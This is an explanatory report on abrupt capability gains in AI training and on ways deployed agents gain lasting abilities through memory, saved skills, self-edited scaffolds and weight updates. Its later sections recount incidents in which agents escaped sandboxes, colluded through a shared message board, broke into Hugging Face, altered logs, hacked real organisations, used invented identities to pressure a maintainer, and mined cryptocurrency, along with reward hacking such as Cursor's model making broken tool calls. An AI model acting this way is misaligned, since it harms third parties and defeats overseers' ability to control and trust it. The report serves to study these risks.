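In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) compared Pythia models, a public set with copies saved throughout training. They used ten seeds at each of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. One task was to continue a repeated sequence of numbers. Some of the smaller models never learned it. At each of the two largest sizes, all ten models learned it, but at different points in training.

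In a typical run, the probability of the right answer stayed very low and then jumped between one saved copy of the model and the next. The researchers took the attention patterns from the copy after the jump and imposed them on the copy just before it, which recovered most of the missing performance. The earlier copy apparently had most of what it needed but didn't yet draw on the right parts of the text. The copies were 1,000 steps apart for most of the run, so the jump might look more gradual if copies were saved more often.

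Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, argue that chance also explains many jumps between model sizes. They trained small transformers with hundreds of random seeds to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40 digits. At many sizes the models split into a group that could do the longer sums and a group that couldn't, with few in between. The two groups remained when the researchers replaced the strict score with a continuous one. The share of models that succeeded rose gradually with size.

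Suppose that 30% of training runs succeed at one model size and 60% at the next. A developer who trains one model of each size has a 42% chance of seeing the smaller one fail and the larger one succeed. The larger size would then seem to have unlocked the ability, although it only doubled the chance that a run succeeds.

Training a large model hundreds of times would cost too much, so Zhao and colleagues took a pre-trained model with half a billion parameters, Qwen2.5-0.5B, and randomly reset its final layers 80 times. They continued training each version on a mixture of news and multiple-choice questions. When questions made up 5% of the mixture, most of the 80 models scored near zero. At 10% they split into two groups, and above 20% all of them scored at least as well as guessing. A model three times as large did so consistently at 10%. Much of the difference between the groups came from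 whether a model had learned to answer in multiple-choice format, so this is weaker evidence about deeper skills.

These results complicate both sides of the dispute over emergence. Some jumps remain when the scoring method changes, as Wei and colleagues would expect, but the model size at which a jump appears may be a poor guide to the size at which the ability becomes possible.

### Can anyone predict the jump?

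If an ability depends on a simpler mechanism, developers could watch for that mechanism as an early warning. Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, tried this on 30 small transformers with identical settings. He recorded when each model formed the attention head that tracks the previous token, and used this to predict when it would gain the ability to continue patterns. The models formed this head in almost the same order as they gained the ability (a rank correlation of 0.977). The warning typically came 975 steps before the ability appeared, about 15% of the training run.

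Howe also designed a test to make his rule fail. He trained models on an artificial language in which tracking the previous token was useful in itself, and blocked them from gaining the full ability. The simple warning sign gave a false alarm in all ten runs, while a rule that combined several parts of the mechanism gave none.

This is a single-author preprint, and Howe limits his claims to small models and to named abilities whose precursors researchers already know. The second limit is more serious here because an ability that nobody foresaw has no known precursor, so nobody would be watching for it.

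*A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models* (2025) raises the possibility, which it leaves for future research to establish, that whole classes of abilities tend to appear at certain levels of training loss. This would give developers a more general warning, and they could prepare tests before a run reached one of those levels.

### Abrupt gains under reinforcement learning

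In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task many times, and the training program makes the behavior that earned high rewards more likely. For coding tasks, the reward is often 1 if the code passes every test case and 0 if it doesn't.

Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *RL Grokking Recipe*, used puzzles from the game Manufactoria, rewritten in a programming language they created so that no model could have seen the solutions. They chose puzzles that Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a four-billion-parameter model, failed to solve in 128 attempts each. Ordinary training produced no improvement because it relies on comparing better and worse attempts at the same puzzle, and every attempt scored zero.

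They therefore began by giving partial credit for each test case passed. This stopped helping after about 100 steps, when the model still produced hardly any complete solutions. They then switched back to the all-or-nothing reward. The model's success rate stayed below 1% for about 450 steps, then climbed suddenly to nearly 100%.

Such a plateau can end abruptly because each improvement produces more useful examples, which speed up the next improvement. The training program made 16 attempts at each puzzle. At a success rate of 0.1%, only about 1.6% of these groups of 16 contain a success to learn from, compared with about 81% at a success rate of 10%. *On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics* (2026) derives a similar pattern mathematically for tasks of increasing length, with plateaus that take up most of the training time.

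Strict scoring distorts what testers see, and because the same score is used as the reward in training, it also affects what the model learns and when.

Researchers still dispute whether the model gained something new. Sceptics cited by Sun and colleagues argue that reinforcement learning only makes a model more reliable at things it could already do occasionally, since the original model often does as well if given enough attempts. The puzzle results count against a general version of that claim, although 128 failures can't establish that success was impossible. The recipe also failed on a harder group of puzzles, where the model's score stayed at zero even with partial credit.

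Another of their experiments is more relevant to sanction. They trained the model to write simulations of bouncing balls, with separate exercises for skills such as handling moving containers, gravity and several balls. Performance on the training problems jumped at around step 200. The model then solved 60–70% of test problems that combined two of the skills, up from almost none. A developer who had approved training on each skill would also have got the combinations. But the model still solved almost none of the problems that needed a different kind of solution.

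### How much of this applies to frontier models?

The experiments on seeds and reinforcement learning described above used models with at most four billion parameters, while GPT-3 had 175 billion in 2020. The timing of any jump in these experiments is therefore not a reliable guide to when one would occur in a frontier model.

Baherwani and colleagues found that larger models learned the same tasks earlier and more reliably, which suggests that learning is smoother at large scale. But a larger model may be just as erratic on tasks it can only barely learn, and developers have the least experience with those tasks. This is a guess based on results from small models. Testing it properly would require training a frontier model many times, which nobody is likely to pay for.

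A frontier developer also trains on many kinds of tasks at once, and the usual summary figures average over them, which could easily hide a jump in one skill. Sun and colleagues make this point about benchmarks that mix easy and hard problems, and recommend tracking the hard ones separately. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still describes the suddenness of emergent abilities as contested, which seems fair for large models, although the evidence that some abilities arrive abruptly in small models is now strong.

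### Emergent misalignment

The word "emergent" is also used for a different phenomenon. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley and colleagues (2025) further trained language models on examples in which an assistant gave users code with security flaws and didn't tell them. Some of the resulting models then gave hostile or harmful answers to questions unrelated to code. When the user in the examples asked for insecure code for a computer security class, the effect largely disappeared.

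Nobody asked for this change, but it is mainly a change in disposition rather than ability. The original models could already produce hostile sentences on request, and the extra training made them do so without being asked. A test of what a model *can* do might show no difference before and after the extra training.

### Abrupt learning compared with an approved update

| | Abrupt gain in training | Approved update |
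|---|---|---|
| Who decided? | People chose the data and rewards; nobody chose the ability or when it would appear | A named person accepted specified changes |
| What record exists? | Training logs and saved copies of the weights, which reveal the ability only to someone who tests for it | The proposal, the test results and the decision |
| When do people test it? | After it has appeared, if at all | Before release, against a baseline |
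| How do they reverse it? | Return to an earlier copy and lose everything learned since, or train the model further | Restore the previous version |

Once somebody suspects an ability, the saved copies can be used to find when it appeared. Baherwani and colleagues had 154 copies for each Pythia run. They tested one from the middle of the run, then one from the middle of the half that contained the change, and so on. This takes at most eight tests, provided that the model doesn't lose the ability again along the way.

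An approved update can also include an abrupt gain that nobody tested for. Suppose the software company trains its coding agent to fix bugs, and late in the run the model becomes able to escape the sandbox. The company can still go back to the old version, but it won't know to do so unless someone discovers the new ability.

The company can also miss a sudden jump by testing too early. If it runs its safety tests on a copy from step 400 but releases the model from step 600, the tests will miss an ability that appears at step 450. Repeating the tests on the final copy solves this problem for every ability the tests cover.

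## How can a deployed system gain a lasting ability without an approved update?

A deployed AI system can gain a lasting ability without anyone releasing a new version whenever something it writes or obtains is still there the next time it runs.

| Route | What survives a restart | Who might have approved it | How people undo it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notes in stored memory | Text that the software loads into later sessions | Whoever switched the memory on or reviewed the notes | Delete the notes and any later notes that repeat them |
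| Saved tools and skills | Programs and written procedures | Whoever let the agent save them or reviewed each one | Delete the skill and any others that contain it |
| Edits to the scaffold | The agent's altered program, if it saved the changes | Whoever gave it write access to its own code | Restore an earlier copy of the program |
| Changes to the weights | The new weights | The developer who set up the training and released the result | Restore earlier weights and lose later learning |
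| New credentials, accounts or computing power | Access outside the model | The owner of the account or the budget | Revoke the credentials, close the accounts and shut down the machines |

Products on sale in 2026 save notes and skills between sessions, and at least one company updates a model's weights from its customers' use several times a day. The evidence on agents that rewrite their own program comes mainly from research. Evidence on agents that take credentials nobody gave them has to come from incidents, because no vendor advertises such an agent.

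### Notes in stored memory

The retailer's refund agent gained its ability through saved notes, which the retailer had approved only in general terms.

Agents in Anthropic's Claude Managed Agents service keep memories as files. Anthropic's *Built-in memory for Claude Managed Agents* describes a log of which agent and session each memory came from. Developers can restore earlier versions of a memory and give an agent read-only access to shared memory.

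In May 2026 Anthropic added "dreaming", a scheduled job in which a model reads an agent's memory and past sessions, looks for patterns and reorganises the memory. Customers can let these updates happen automatically or review the changes first, according to Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* (2026). They also decide how often their agents dream (SiliconANGLE, 2026). Harvey, which makes software for lawyers, found that completion rates rose about sixfold in its own tests, partly because its agents remembered workarounds for particular file types. Anthropic doesn't give the starting rate, so it is hard to tell how much the agents gained.

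Dreaming is still a research preview. According to Anthropic's *Dreams*, each dream can use up to 100 past sessions and writes its results to a separate memory, leaving the old one unchanged. A customer who dislikes the new memory can discard it. Discarding it is harder once the agent has used it for a month, because going back would lose everything the agent saved in that time. The old transcripts also remain until someone deletes them, so a later dream could produce the same bad lesson again.

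*Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026), a survey, points out that controls on tools and workflows can block an action but usually leave the earlier memory behind it unrepaired. If the retailer's payment system rejected a refund order, the agent might well try again the next week, because the procedure would still be in its notes.

### Saved tools and skills

A saved tool can carry out a task that a note only describes. The best-known early example is Voyager, an agent that plays the video game Minecraft. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2023), in *Voyager*, used OpenAI's GPT-4 without access to its weights, so all the learning took place in a library of programs:

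1. GPT-4 proposes a task suited to the agent's progress so far.
2. It writes a program for the task, with up to five related programs from the library as help.
3. The software runs the program in the game and returns any errors, and GPT-4 revises it. After four unsuccessful rounds, the agent moves on to another task.
4. A second instance of GPT-4 checks whether the agent has completed the task. If so, the software saves the program under a searchable description.

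Voyager found 63 different items in 160 rounds of prompting, 3.3 times as many as the agents it was compared with. Wang and colleagues then moved it to a new world with an empty inventory and gave it four unfamiliar tasks, three times each. It succeeded in all 12 attempts, averaging 18 to 21 rounds depending on the task. Without the library it succeeded in 11 of 12 but needed 26 to 36 rounds, so the library mostly saved time on these tasks.

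Voyager's library made a bigger difference to another agent, AutoGPT, which failed all 12 attempts on its own and succeeded in four with the library. An ability can evidently move between agents as a set of files. A company that had tested AutoGPT by itself would have underestimated what it could do once someone shared the library.

People gave Voyager the basic game commands and an overall goal, to discover as many diverse things as possible. It could act only inside Minecraft. But nobody approved the individual programs it wrote, and later programs could build on earlier ones. To remove one ability, someone would have to check which other programs used or repeated its code.

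Agents that save skills are now ordinary products. Nous Research says the main features of its *Hermes Agent* include "autonomous skill creation" and improving those skills during use.

### Edits to the agent's own scaffold

An agent that can edit its own program can change how it approaches every later task. In theory, a "Gödel machine" would rewrite itself only after proving that the change was beneficial. Nobody can produce such proofs for real AI systems, so *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) replaced them with tests.

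The experiment began with a simple coding agent that used the model Claude 3.5 Sonnet and had two tools, one for running commands and one for editing files. In each of 80 rounds, the software picked an agent from an archive, favouring those with high scores and few descendants. That agent studied the logs of its own test results, proposed a new feature and added it to its own code. The software then tested the new version and added it to the archive if it could still edit code.

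The share of tasks solved on part of SWE-bench, a set of repairs to real software projects, rose from 20% to 50%. On 50 tasks from Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages, the score rose from 14% to 38%. The score on the full Polyglot set also more than doubled, from 14.2% to 30.7%. The gain was smaller there probably because the search had favoured versions that happened to do well on the 50 tasks.

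The new features were fairly mundane. One version could edit a few lines of a file instead of replacing the whole file, and another made several attempts at a task and picked the best. The features also worked with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which had played no part in the search. With that model, the original agent solved 19% of tasks and the evolved agent solved 59.5%. A company that replaces the model inside an agent may therefore keep abilities that the old model wrote into the scaffold.

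Zhang and colleagues ran the agents in sandboxes with time limits and limited network access, monitored the changes, and never used the agents for real work. They found no harmful behaviour. They approved the search and its limits rather than each edit. They could also restore any version in the archive, a safeguard that worked because the agents could not change the archive or the rules for choosing parents.

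*Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) describes two systems, Hyperagents and Gödel Agent, that can also edit the procedure they use to modify themselves. The operator of such a system should keep backup copies where that procedure can't reach them.

Some agents change themselves during a task. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) gives the example of Live-SWE-Agent, which alters its own tools while repairing software. Gödel Agent uses "monkey patching", which replaces parts of a program while it runs. A restart normally undoes such a patch unless the agent has also saved it to a file.

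### Changes to the weights

A model can also help to retrain itself. Zweiger, Pari and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Adapting Language Models*, present a method called SEAL, in which a model reads new material and writes a "self-edit", consisting of training examples and sometimes training settings. Ordinary training on the self-edit then produces new weights:

θ′ = SFT(θ, SE),

where θ is the old weights, SE the self-edit and SFT the training step. An outer loop tests the new weights and rewards the self-edits that improved the results, so the model gets better at writing material to learn from.

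In one experiment, a model with seven billion parameters learned facts from a short passage and then answered questions without seeing it.

| What the model trained on | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Nothing new | 32.7% |
| The passage | 33.5% |
| The passage and its own notes, before it had practised writing them | 39.7% |
| The passage and notes by GPT-4.1, a much larger model | 46.3% |
| The passage and its own notes, after practice with SEAL | 47.0% |

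When the model learned 200 passages together, it scored 43.8%. In a second experiment, a smaller model chose how to train itself on visual puzzles. It succeeded in 72.5% of attempts, compared with 20% before it had practised and none when it did no training. But Zweiger and colleagues tested it on only eight puzzles, all from a set they had filtered to include only those the model could solve with the right settings. With a training recipe designed by people, the model solved all eight.

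People kept a good deal of control over these experiments. They chose the passages and puzzles, and each came with questions or answers that determined the reward. The follow-up *Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation* (2026) points out that a self-edit could in principle be any code. In both studies, however, it could only supply data and settings to a fixed training procedure.

SEAL stored each update in an adapter, a small set of extra numbers added to the model. Removing the adapter undoes the update, unless someone has merged the adapter into the main weights. Undoing one update in a long series is harder. When Zweiger and colleagues applied updates one after another, the model gradually got worse at answering questions about earlier passages.

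Commercial products can also change their weights through use, though in the case of Cursor, a code-editor company, the company runs the training. In March 2026, according to Daily Dose of Data Science, Cursor described a system that can release a new version of its Composer model as often as every five hours. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes how Cursor collects billions of tokens from customers' sessions, converts the customers' reactions into rewards and adjusts all the weights. Cursor then tests the new version and releases it if nothing has become significantly worse.

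Cursor reported that, in a comparison on live users, the share of the model's edits that stayed in customers' code rose by 2.28% and dissatisfied replies fell by 3.13%. The model also learned two unwanted habits. Cursor had been discarding training examples with incorrect tool calls, so the model began making broken calls on tasks it was likely to fail, to avoid the penalty for failing. It also learned to avoid risky edits by asking customers questions. Cursor noticed the second habit because it was monitoring how often the model edited code, and it changed the rewards to correct both habits.

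These habits are changes in disposition, since the model could presumably already ask questions and make broken calls. But the same process could strengthen an ability that nobody was monitoring. Cursor's releases follow a procedure, so they are closer to approved updates than the refund agent's notes are. However, Cursor tests for regressions, so it could miss a new ability that doesn't make anything worse.

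Cursor had already trained Tab, which suggests a programmer's next edit, on the suggestions that users accept and reject. Cursor says it is unusual to release retrained models frequently, so most products that seem to learn from their users probably rely on stored memory.

### Gaining access without gaining skill

Suppose the refund agent finds an administrator's password in an old support ticket and saves it. The password gives the agent permissions meant for the administrator, so it can now issue refunds of any size. The model has learned nothing about refunds, and a test of its skill would give the same result as the day before.

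The reverse is also possible. The agent's notes might contain a correct refund procedure while the payment system rejects every order from its account. The agent would then have gained a skill without permission to use it. Staff who remove only the notes or only the password leave the other in place.

Leaving a password in a ticket doesn't give an agent approval to use it. If the agent uses the password to create a second account, its access can be hard to reverse, because changing the password would leave that account open.

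Extra computing power lets an agent make more attempts at a problem, though it doesn't improve the model itself. If the agent can tell which attempt worked, renting more machines has much the same effect as becoming more skilled. The gain lasts as long as someone keeps paying for the machines.

An agent can also act on a permission it wrongly remembers having. *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (2026) cites a benchmark, EAL-Bench, on how false memories of authorisation can lead agents to take unauthorised actions. For example, the refund agent might save "the manager approved this refund" as "the manager approves refunds". Its skill and access wouldn't change, but it would be more likely to use them. A limit in the payment system would still hold, because it doesn't depend on the agent's memory.

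### Harmful changes that nobody intended

The experiments above mostly measured whether agents became better at their tasks. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) looked for harmful side effects, which they call "misevolution". They studied changes to an agent's weights, memory, tools or workflow (the order of steps in the scaffold), but did not study agents gaining new credentials.

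To study the effects of changes to weights, researchers tested several open models before and after the models trained on tasks they had generated themselves. Safety scores fell in every case. The decline was gradual over a run of 200 training steps. After training on tasks built around its own failures, an agent that operates a computer lost its tendency to refuse harmful instructions and stopped avoiding phishing websites. Safety can decline even when the self-generated training data contains nothing harmful.

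Shao and colleagues tested a memory agent and a workflow agent on requests for harmful code. The memory agent used Qwen3-Coder-480B, a large open model, and had collected strategies for repairing software over three rounds. The workflow agent used the smaller Qwen2.5-72B, and an automatic search had revised the steps it follows 20 times to improve its programming.

| Agent | Refused, before | Refused, after | Attack succeeded, before | Attack succeeded, after |
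|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory | 99.4% | 54.4% | 0.6% | 20.6% |
| Workflow | 36.3% | 5.6% | 54.4% | 83.1% |

The revised workflow, which looked harmless, produced three answers and selected the best one. It tended to select more detailed answers, which were more dangerous when the request was harmful.

Another memory experiment resembles the story of the refund agent. Shao and colleagues wrote 40 cases in sales, customer service, medicine and finance, each with a history of actions and their ratings. They gave these to seven models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. In 71.8% of cases on average, the models chose an action that had earned good ratings but harmed the user or the business. None did so without the history. In one case, a patient had been shot, and the medical agent offered reassurance and suggested deep breathing.

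The researchers wrote those histories themselves, so the result shows what a misleading memory can do but not how often one forms. They also simulated 100 rounds of customer service in which the agent built up its own memory. Its answers stayed about as safe until round 60, when they suddenly became much less safe. Shortly before, it had granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating. The test was small, with ten questions every ten rounds, but it suggests that a single event can change an agent's later behaviour.

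In the tool experiments, eight models each faced 25 pairs of tasks. The first task in each pair was harmless, such as writing a tool to unpack an archive, and the second involved a security risk, such as an archive designed to overwrite system files. On average, 65.5% of the second tasks ended unsafely, and the rate ranged from 56% for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 76% for GPT-4o. Slightly more than half of the unsafe results came from a flawed tool. In the rest, the tool was sound but the agent used it without proper checks, so inspecting saved tools would have missed these cases.

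Agents were even worse at judging other people's code. Shao and colleagues hid malicious code in copies of eight popular software projects, producing 371 samples, and asked six models to turn them into tools. The most cautious model refused only 7.3% of the time, but this rose to 69% when the prompt told it to check for safety first.

Simple remedies helped with the other routes too, but none restored the original level of safety. Telling the memory agent to treat its memories as references rather than rules raised its refusal rate from 54.4% to 66.9%.

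Much of this evidence concerns willingness rather than ability. The coding agents could presumably write harmful code from the start and became more willing to do so. The tool experiments come closer to an unsanctioned capability gain, because the agent ends up with a new working tool that nobody has checked for flaws.

### Saved skills that carry harm into later sessions

Two other papers support the general finding with different experiments. In *MemEvoBench* (2026), attacks succeeded much less often when researchers removed the accumulated memory. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) also tests memory and tools, and warns that an agent may keep reusing a flawed early tool as its tool library grows.

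*Practice Makes Unsafe* (Mao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) isolated the effect of saved skills. In its example, a user asks a coding agent to write a script that sends a project's settings files to a team server, and to save this as the standard method. These files can contain passwords. Much later, in a new session, someone asks only for the standard scripts. The agent finds the saved skill and writes a script that sends the files to an outside address.

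The researchers ran 25 sequences of 21 tasks. Nine tasks in each sequence were malicious, nine were related but harmless, and the last three were harmless tasks in a new session. They deleted everything between tasks except the skill library. They tested Claude Code, Codex, Hermes and OpenClaw with several methods of saving skills, for a total of 21 combinations. All 21 combinations saved unsafe skills, and 15 of them caused harm in the new session.

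Mao and colleagues conclude that the risk comes from the process of saving and revising skills itself. That conclusion seems too strong, because all four agents ran on the same model, MiniMax-M2.7, and the researchers had chosen kinds of attack that worked in earlier trials. The experiment shows that a skill can carry harm into a session with no malicious instruction, but 15 out of 21 is not an estimate of how often this happens in ordinary use.

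They also tested a remedy on OpenClaw. A checking program reviews each new skill and removes unsafe steps, and the system retires skills that later cause harm. This reduced the rate of harm in the new session from 21.3% to 4.0%, but the agent completed less of its legitimate work there. A second version preserved nearly all of that work and reduced the harm rate by 16 percentage points, to about 5%. Neither version requires a person to approve a skill before the agent can use it.

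## Which recorded incidents come closest?

The closest recorded case is the July 2026 intrusion into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their sandboxes, broke into Hugging Face's systems and stayed there for about two and a half days. OpenAI took another week to work out that its own agents were responsible. The agents gained access, tools and one another's help, but nobody has shown that the models behind them gained a new skill.

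The Decoder reports that METR, a research organisation that tests frontier models, has recorded 44 cases in which an agent built by a large AI company escaped from a test, falsified its results or did something its users did not want. Three of the cases below come from hacking tests, one from training and one from a voice product.

### The Hugging Face intrusion

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a set of tasks in which an agent must attack software through a specified weakness and retrieve a hidden string of text, called a flag, as proof. The agents ran without the filters that OpenAI uses in its products, because OpenAI wanted to find out the most the models could do. Each agent had its own sandbox with no internet access, and OpenAI intended to keep the agents apart, but they all shared an internal server that supplied software packages.

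Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI studying the agents' messages and about 1,300 transcripts. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report that roughly 1,200 agents used the shared server as a message board. The agents sent one another more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July, and about 700 of these agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, so most never used the board.

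The agents that started looking for a way out usually had impossible tasks. In its technical report of August 2026, OpenAI says that no model has ever solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, and that 93% of the tasks discussed on the board came from those 198. Agents with impossible tasks tried to get the automatic scorer to pass them anyway. Within hours they had worked out how to produce the flags, but they assumed the scorer would also check how they had obtained them. Much of what they did next was an attempt to defeat this check, though as far as Wijk and colleagues could tell, OpenAI had never switched one on.

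The agents were surprisingly organised. While one agent was active, it handed out about a tenth of all the assignments on the board. Others risked failing their own tasks to collect information for the group. After an agent found Hugging Face login credentials exposed on the public internet, the group looked for clues about the scorer on Hugging Face's servers. Between 11 and 13 July, agents ran code on 41 of the company's dataset-processing workers, gained administrator access to one of its computer clusters and downloaded four private code repositories.

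OpenAI's report says the agents were looking for solutions online, but the outside investigators, Wijk and colleagues, think they mainly wanted to understand the scorer, since many were already confident that their tasks had no solution. The second explanation is more worrying because it means the agents were studying the mechanism that judged their work. However, their written reasoning about tampering concerned only the automatic scorer, not the people at OpenAI.

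The two reports also seem to conflict about the logs. Wijk and colleagues found that in about 7% of their transcripts, agents had altered the record so that it did not match what they had run. These were small trials, but the researchers could not rule out having missed larger ones. OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors ultimately see. The two statements may refer to different records.

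Hugging Face cut off the agents on 13 July. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) announced the intrusion three days later and attributed it to an autonomous agent system, but the company didn't yet know whose. On 19 July, an OpenAI monitoring tool flagged unusual activity on OpenAI's own network, and staff began stopping the tests. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) reports that OpenAI learned the rest of what had happened when it asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials OpenAI's investigators had found, and heard that Hugging Face had already done so. OpenAI disclosed its part in the intrusion on 21 July.

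Cleaning up took longer. Responders removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created and disabled 311 repositories that the agents had used for messages. By 25 July OpenAI had stopped all training and use of the main model involved, an unreleased research model. Four days later it shut down one more copy it had overlooked, from the same family.

### Why the published durations differ

Accounts of the intrusion give durations from two and a half days to more than two months. These figures are consistent because they measure different things.

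The shortest figure, roughly two and a half days, is the company's own, quoted in skybrian's *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*, and covers the time the agents spent inside Hugging Face. It fits OpenAI's record, in which the first disclosure of data from a Hugging Face machine came early on 11 July. A passage from the same timeline, quoted in Schneier's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), covers a longer period of four and a half days, between 9 and 13 July, and about 17,600 actions. This period includes the agents' use of other companies' systems on their way to Hugging Face.

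OpenAI's part of the incident began earlier and ended later. The agents reached the internet just after midnight on 8 July, and other agents were still attacking OpenAI's own infrastructure on 19 July. Wijk and colleagues examined a period starting on 26 June, when agents first gained administrator access to the package server, though nearly all their evidence dates from 7 July or later.

The longest duration is that of the conduct rather than the break-in. An agent left the first message for other agents on 12 May, about ten weeks before OpenAI contained the incident. An agent had written a file of its own to the server on 20 April, but there is no sign that the file was meant for anyone.

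### Did the agents learn this in training?

The agents improvised the message board they used in July, but their training had already rewarded similar conduct.

On 12 May, an agent in a training run needed a file it couldn't reach, so it left a note on the package server asking other agents to upload the file if they found it. Other agents discovered such notes and wrote their own. By 26 May, agents were also using the server to reach the internet. OpenAI took the server offline on 5 July and brought up a rebuilt one the next day. Less than two days later, agents were back on the internet, and they soon had a new message board that worked differently.

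The rebuilt server had no board, so some agent had to think of the idea again. But the research model behind most of the activity had gone through training while the first board existed. OpenAI had also trained it to be persistent and to collaborate with other agents.

The technical report's main explanation is reward hacking, in which a model finds an unintended way to earn a reward. In one training task, an agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original. It got access to the original, copied it and received a positive reward, which made similar behaviour more likely. In another, an agent had to publish a post with a particular timestamp, but the interface had no way to set one. The agent took control of the machine it was running on and changed the time from there.

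To find out how common this was, OpenAI searched the models' chains of thought, the reasoning they write down before acting. In one training run that contributed to the research model, out-of-bounds probing became more common as training went on. The overall rate of unauthorised communication between agents stayed fairly flat, but the more serious kind, such as sharing data with other agents, rose sharply. OpenAI believes the habit began when the models generalised from training with an approved collaboration tool.

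This is good evidence that training strengthened the models' tendency to work around obstacles, but weaker evidence about how much of the July conduct came from training. That is because OpenAI looked for these patterns after the event and doesn't report a comparison with a similar model trained on corrected rewards. Wijk and colleagues did not examine training or check OpenAI's claims about it.

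Circumstances also seem to have mattered a great deal. In preliminary experiments, models' tendency to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym tests fell by a factor of more than 100 when OpenAI ran them with the instructions and software from its products. The presence of other agents mattered too. Of 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours when the attack began, over 90% quickly joined in. Their reasoning showed that they knew the attack was unethical and outside their task, but expected it to help the group. It seems unlikely that so many of them would have attacked Hugging Face if they had been acting alone.

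### Anthropic's six runs

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to check its own hacking tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 runs in which its Claude models could have reached the internet. In six of them, Claude broke into the systems of real organisations. Four of the six runs affected the same organisation, so there were three incidents.

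The prompts told Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet access. This was untrue because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that supplied the test environment. Claude's task was to find a flag on another machine, and the instructions did not limit where it could look.

The three models involved behaved differently when they met signs that their targets were real:

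- Claude Opus 4.7 reached a company that happened to share a name with the fictional target. In all four runs it eventually recognised that the system was real, and in none did it stop for that reason. It got into a database with several hundred rows of the company's data.
- Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious software package to a public registry, where it was available for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. Early in the run, Mythos 5 had reasoned that this would be wrong on the real internet. It then persuaded itself that it was in a simulation, partly because the date on the systems was 2026.
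- An unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one. Later it concluded that the target was real and stopped.

Anthropic describes the techniques, such as exploiting weak passwords, as basic, so the incidents aren't evidence of a new skill. The models gained access to real systems because people had left a connection open by mistake.

It is less clear whether the models acted without instruction. Anthropic had told them to attack, and it argues that the incidents were closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. That is reasonable for the early part of each run, when Claude had been given false information about where it was. It is less convincing for Opus 4.7, which continued after working out where it really was. Anthropic also concedes that Mythos 5 did not behave ideally. The model had tried several ways of getting money to pay for a phone number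 so that it could open the account it needed for the upload.

The rate of one in 23,500 is also less reassuring than it looks, because people outside Anthropic can't calculate how likely Claude is to attack a real system once it finds one. Anthropic doesn't give the number of runs in which Claude found a real system and left it alone.

### The UK institute's ten runs

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, also had an incident in the same month. AISI's *Incident Report* covers a hacking exercise that the institute ran 122 times with seven models. In 10 of those runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions directed at real people or organisations.

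Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, spread over nine of the 43 runs it took part in (21%). GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, took the other two, both in one of its 35 runs (3%). These percentages are a weak basis for comparing the models, because most of the actions belonged to one sustained effort by one Mythos 5 agent.

In the most serious part of that effort, the agent tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers, invented several identities and used them to press one maintainer to approve the code. When someone challenged the proposal in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer rejected the code, and AISI has found no resulting harm. Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* reports that AISI called this the clearest example it had seen of an agent using sustained, potentially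 deceptive behaviour against a real person without specific instructions to do so.

AISI had given the agents internet access so that they could download tools, and none of them escaped from a sandbox. It had also turned off the developers' filters. It had not told the agents to leave real people alone, because that hadn't seemed necessary for models with safety training. A mistake in some of the prompts also led agents to believe that the exercise had no legitimate solution. AISI doesn't think the mistake fully explains their conduct, since some agents went out of bounds even when they had everything they needed to solve the exercise legitimately.

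AISI calls the behaviour new, but it does not show a new capability, since language models could already write persuasive messages under a false name when asked. The surprise was that an agent did so unasked, at length, and to a stranger.

An agent left public messages on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, offering to collaborate with other agents on the same exercise. It also left instructions for reusing the accounts and files it had created, and later agents found and used them. This bears on whether abilities last, because each agent's sandbox was temporary but the accounts were on another company's website. Wiping AISI's machines would not have removed them, so AISI needed GitHub's help to remove what the agent had left.

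### Mining during training and imitation of users' voices

Two older cases involve no hacking exercise. The first concerns ROME, an agent from the Chinese company Alibaba that uses software tools and writes code. *Let It Flow* (2025), a paper by its developers, reports that a firewall flagged suspicious traffic from the servers where they were training it. The developers first suspected a faulty setting or an outside intruder. The alerts recurred at irregular intervals, so the team compared their timing with the training records and traced the traffic to the agent.

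ROME's developers report that the agent opened a connection to a machine outside their network and used some of their processors to mine cryptocurrency. None of its tasks required either. They attribute this behavior to reinforcement learning, as a side effect of letting the agent use tools freely.

An agent that can program can presumably also install mining software, so this too looks like an unrequested use of an existing skill. But mining could have given the agent money, which it did not have before. The account is brief and comes only from the developers, so it is weak evidence of why the agent did it.

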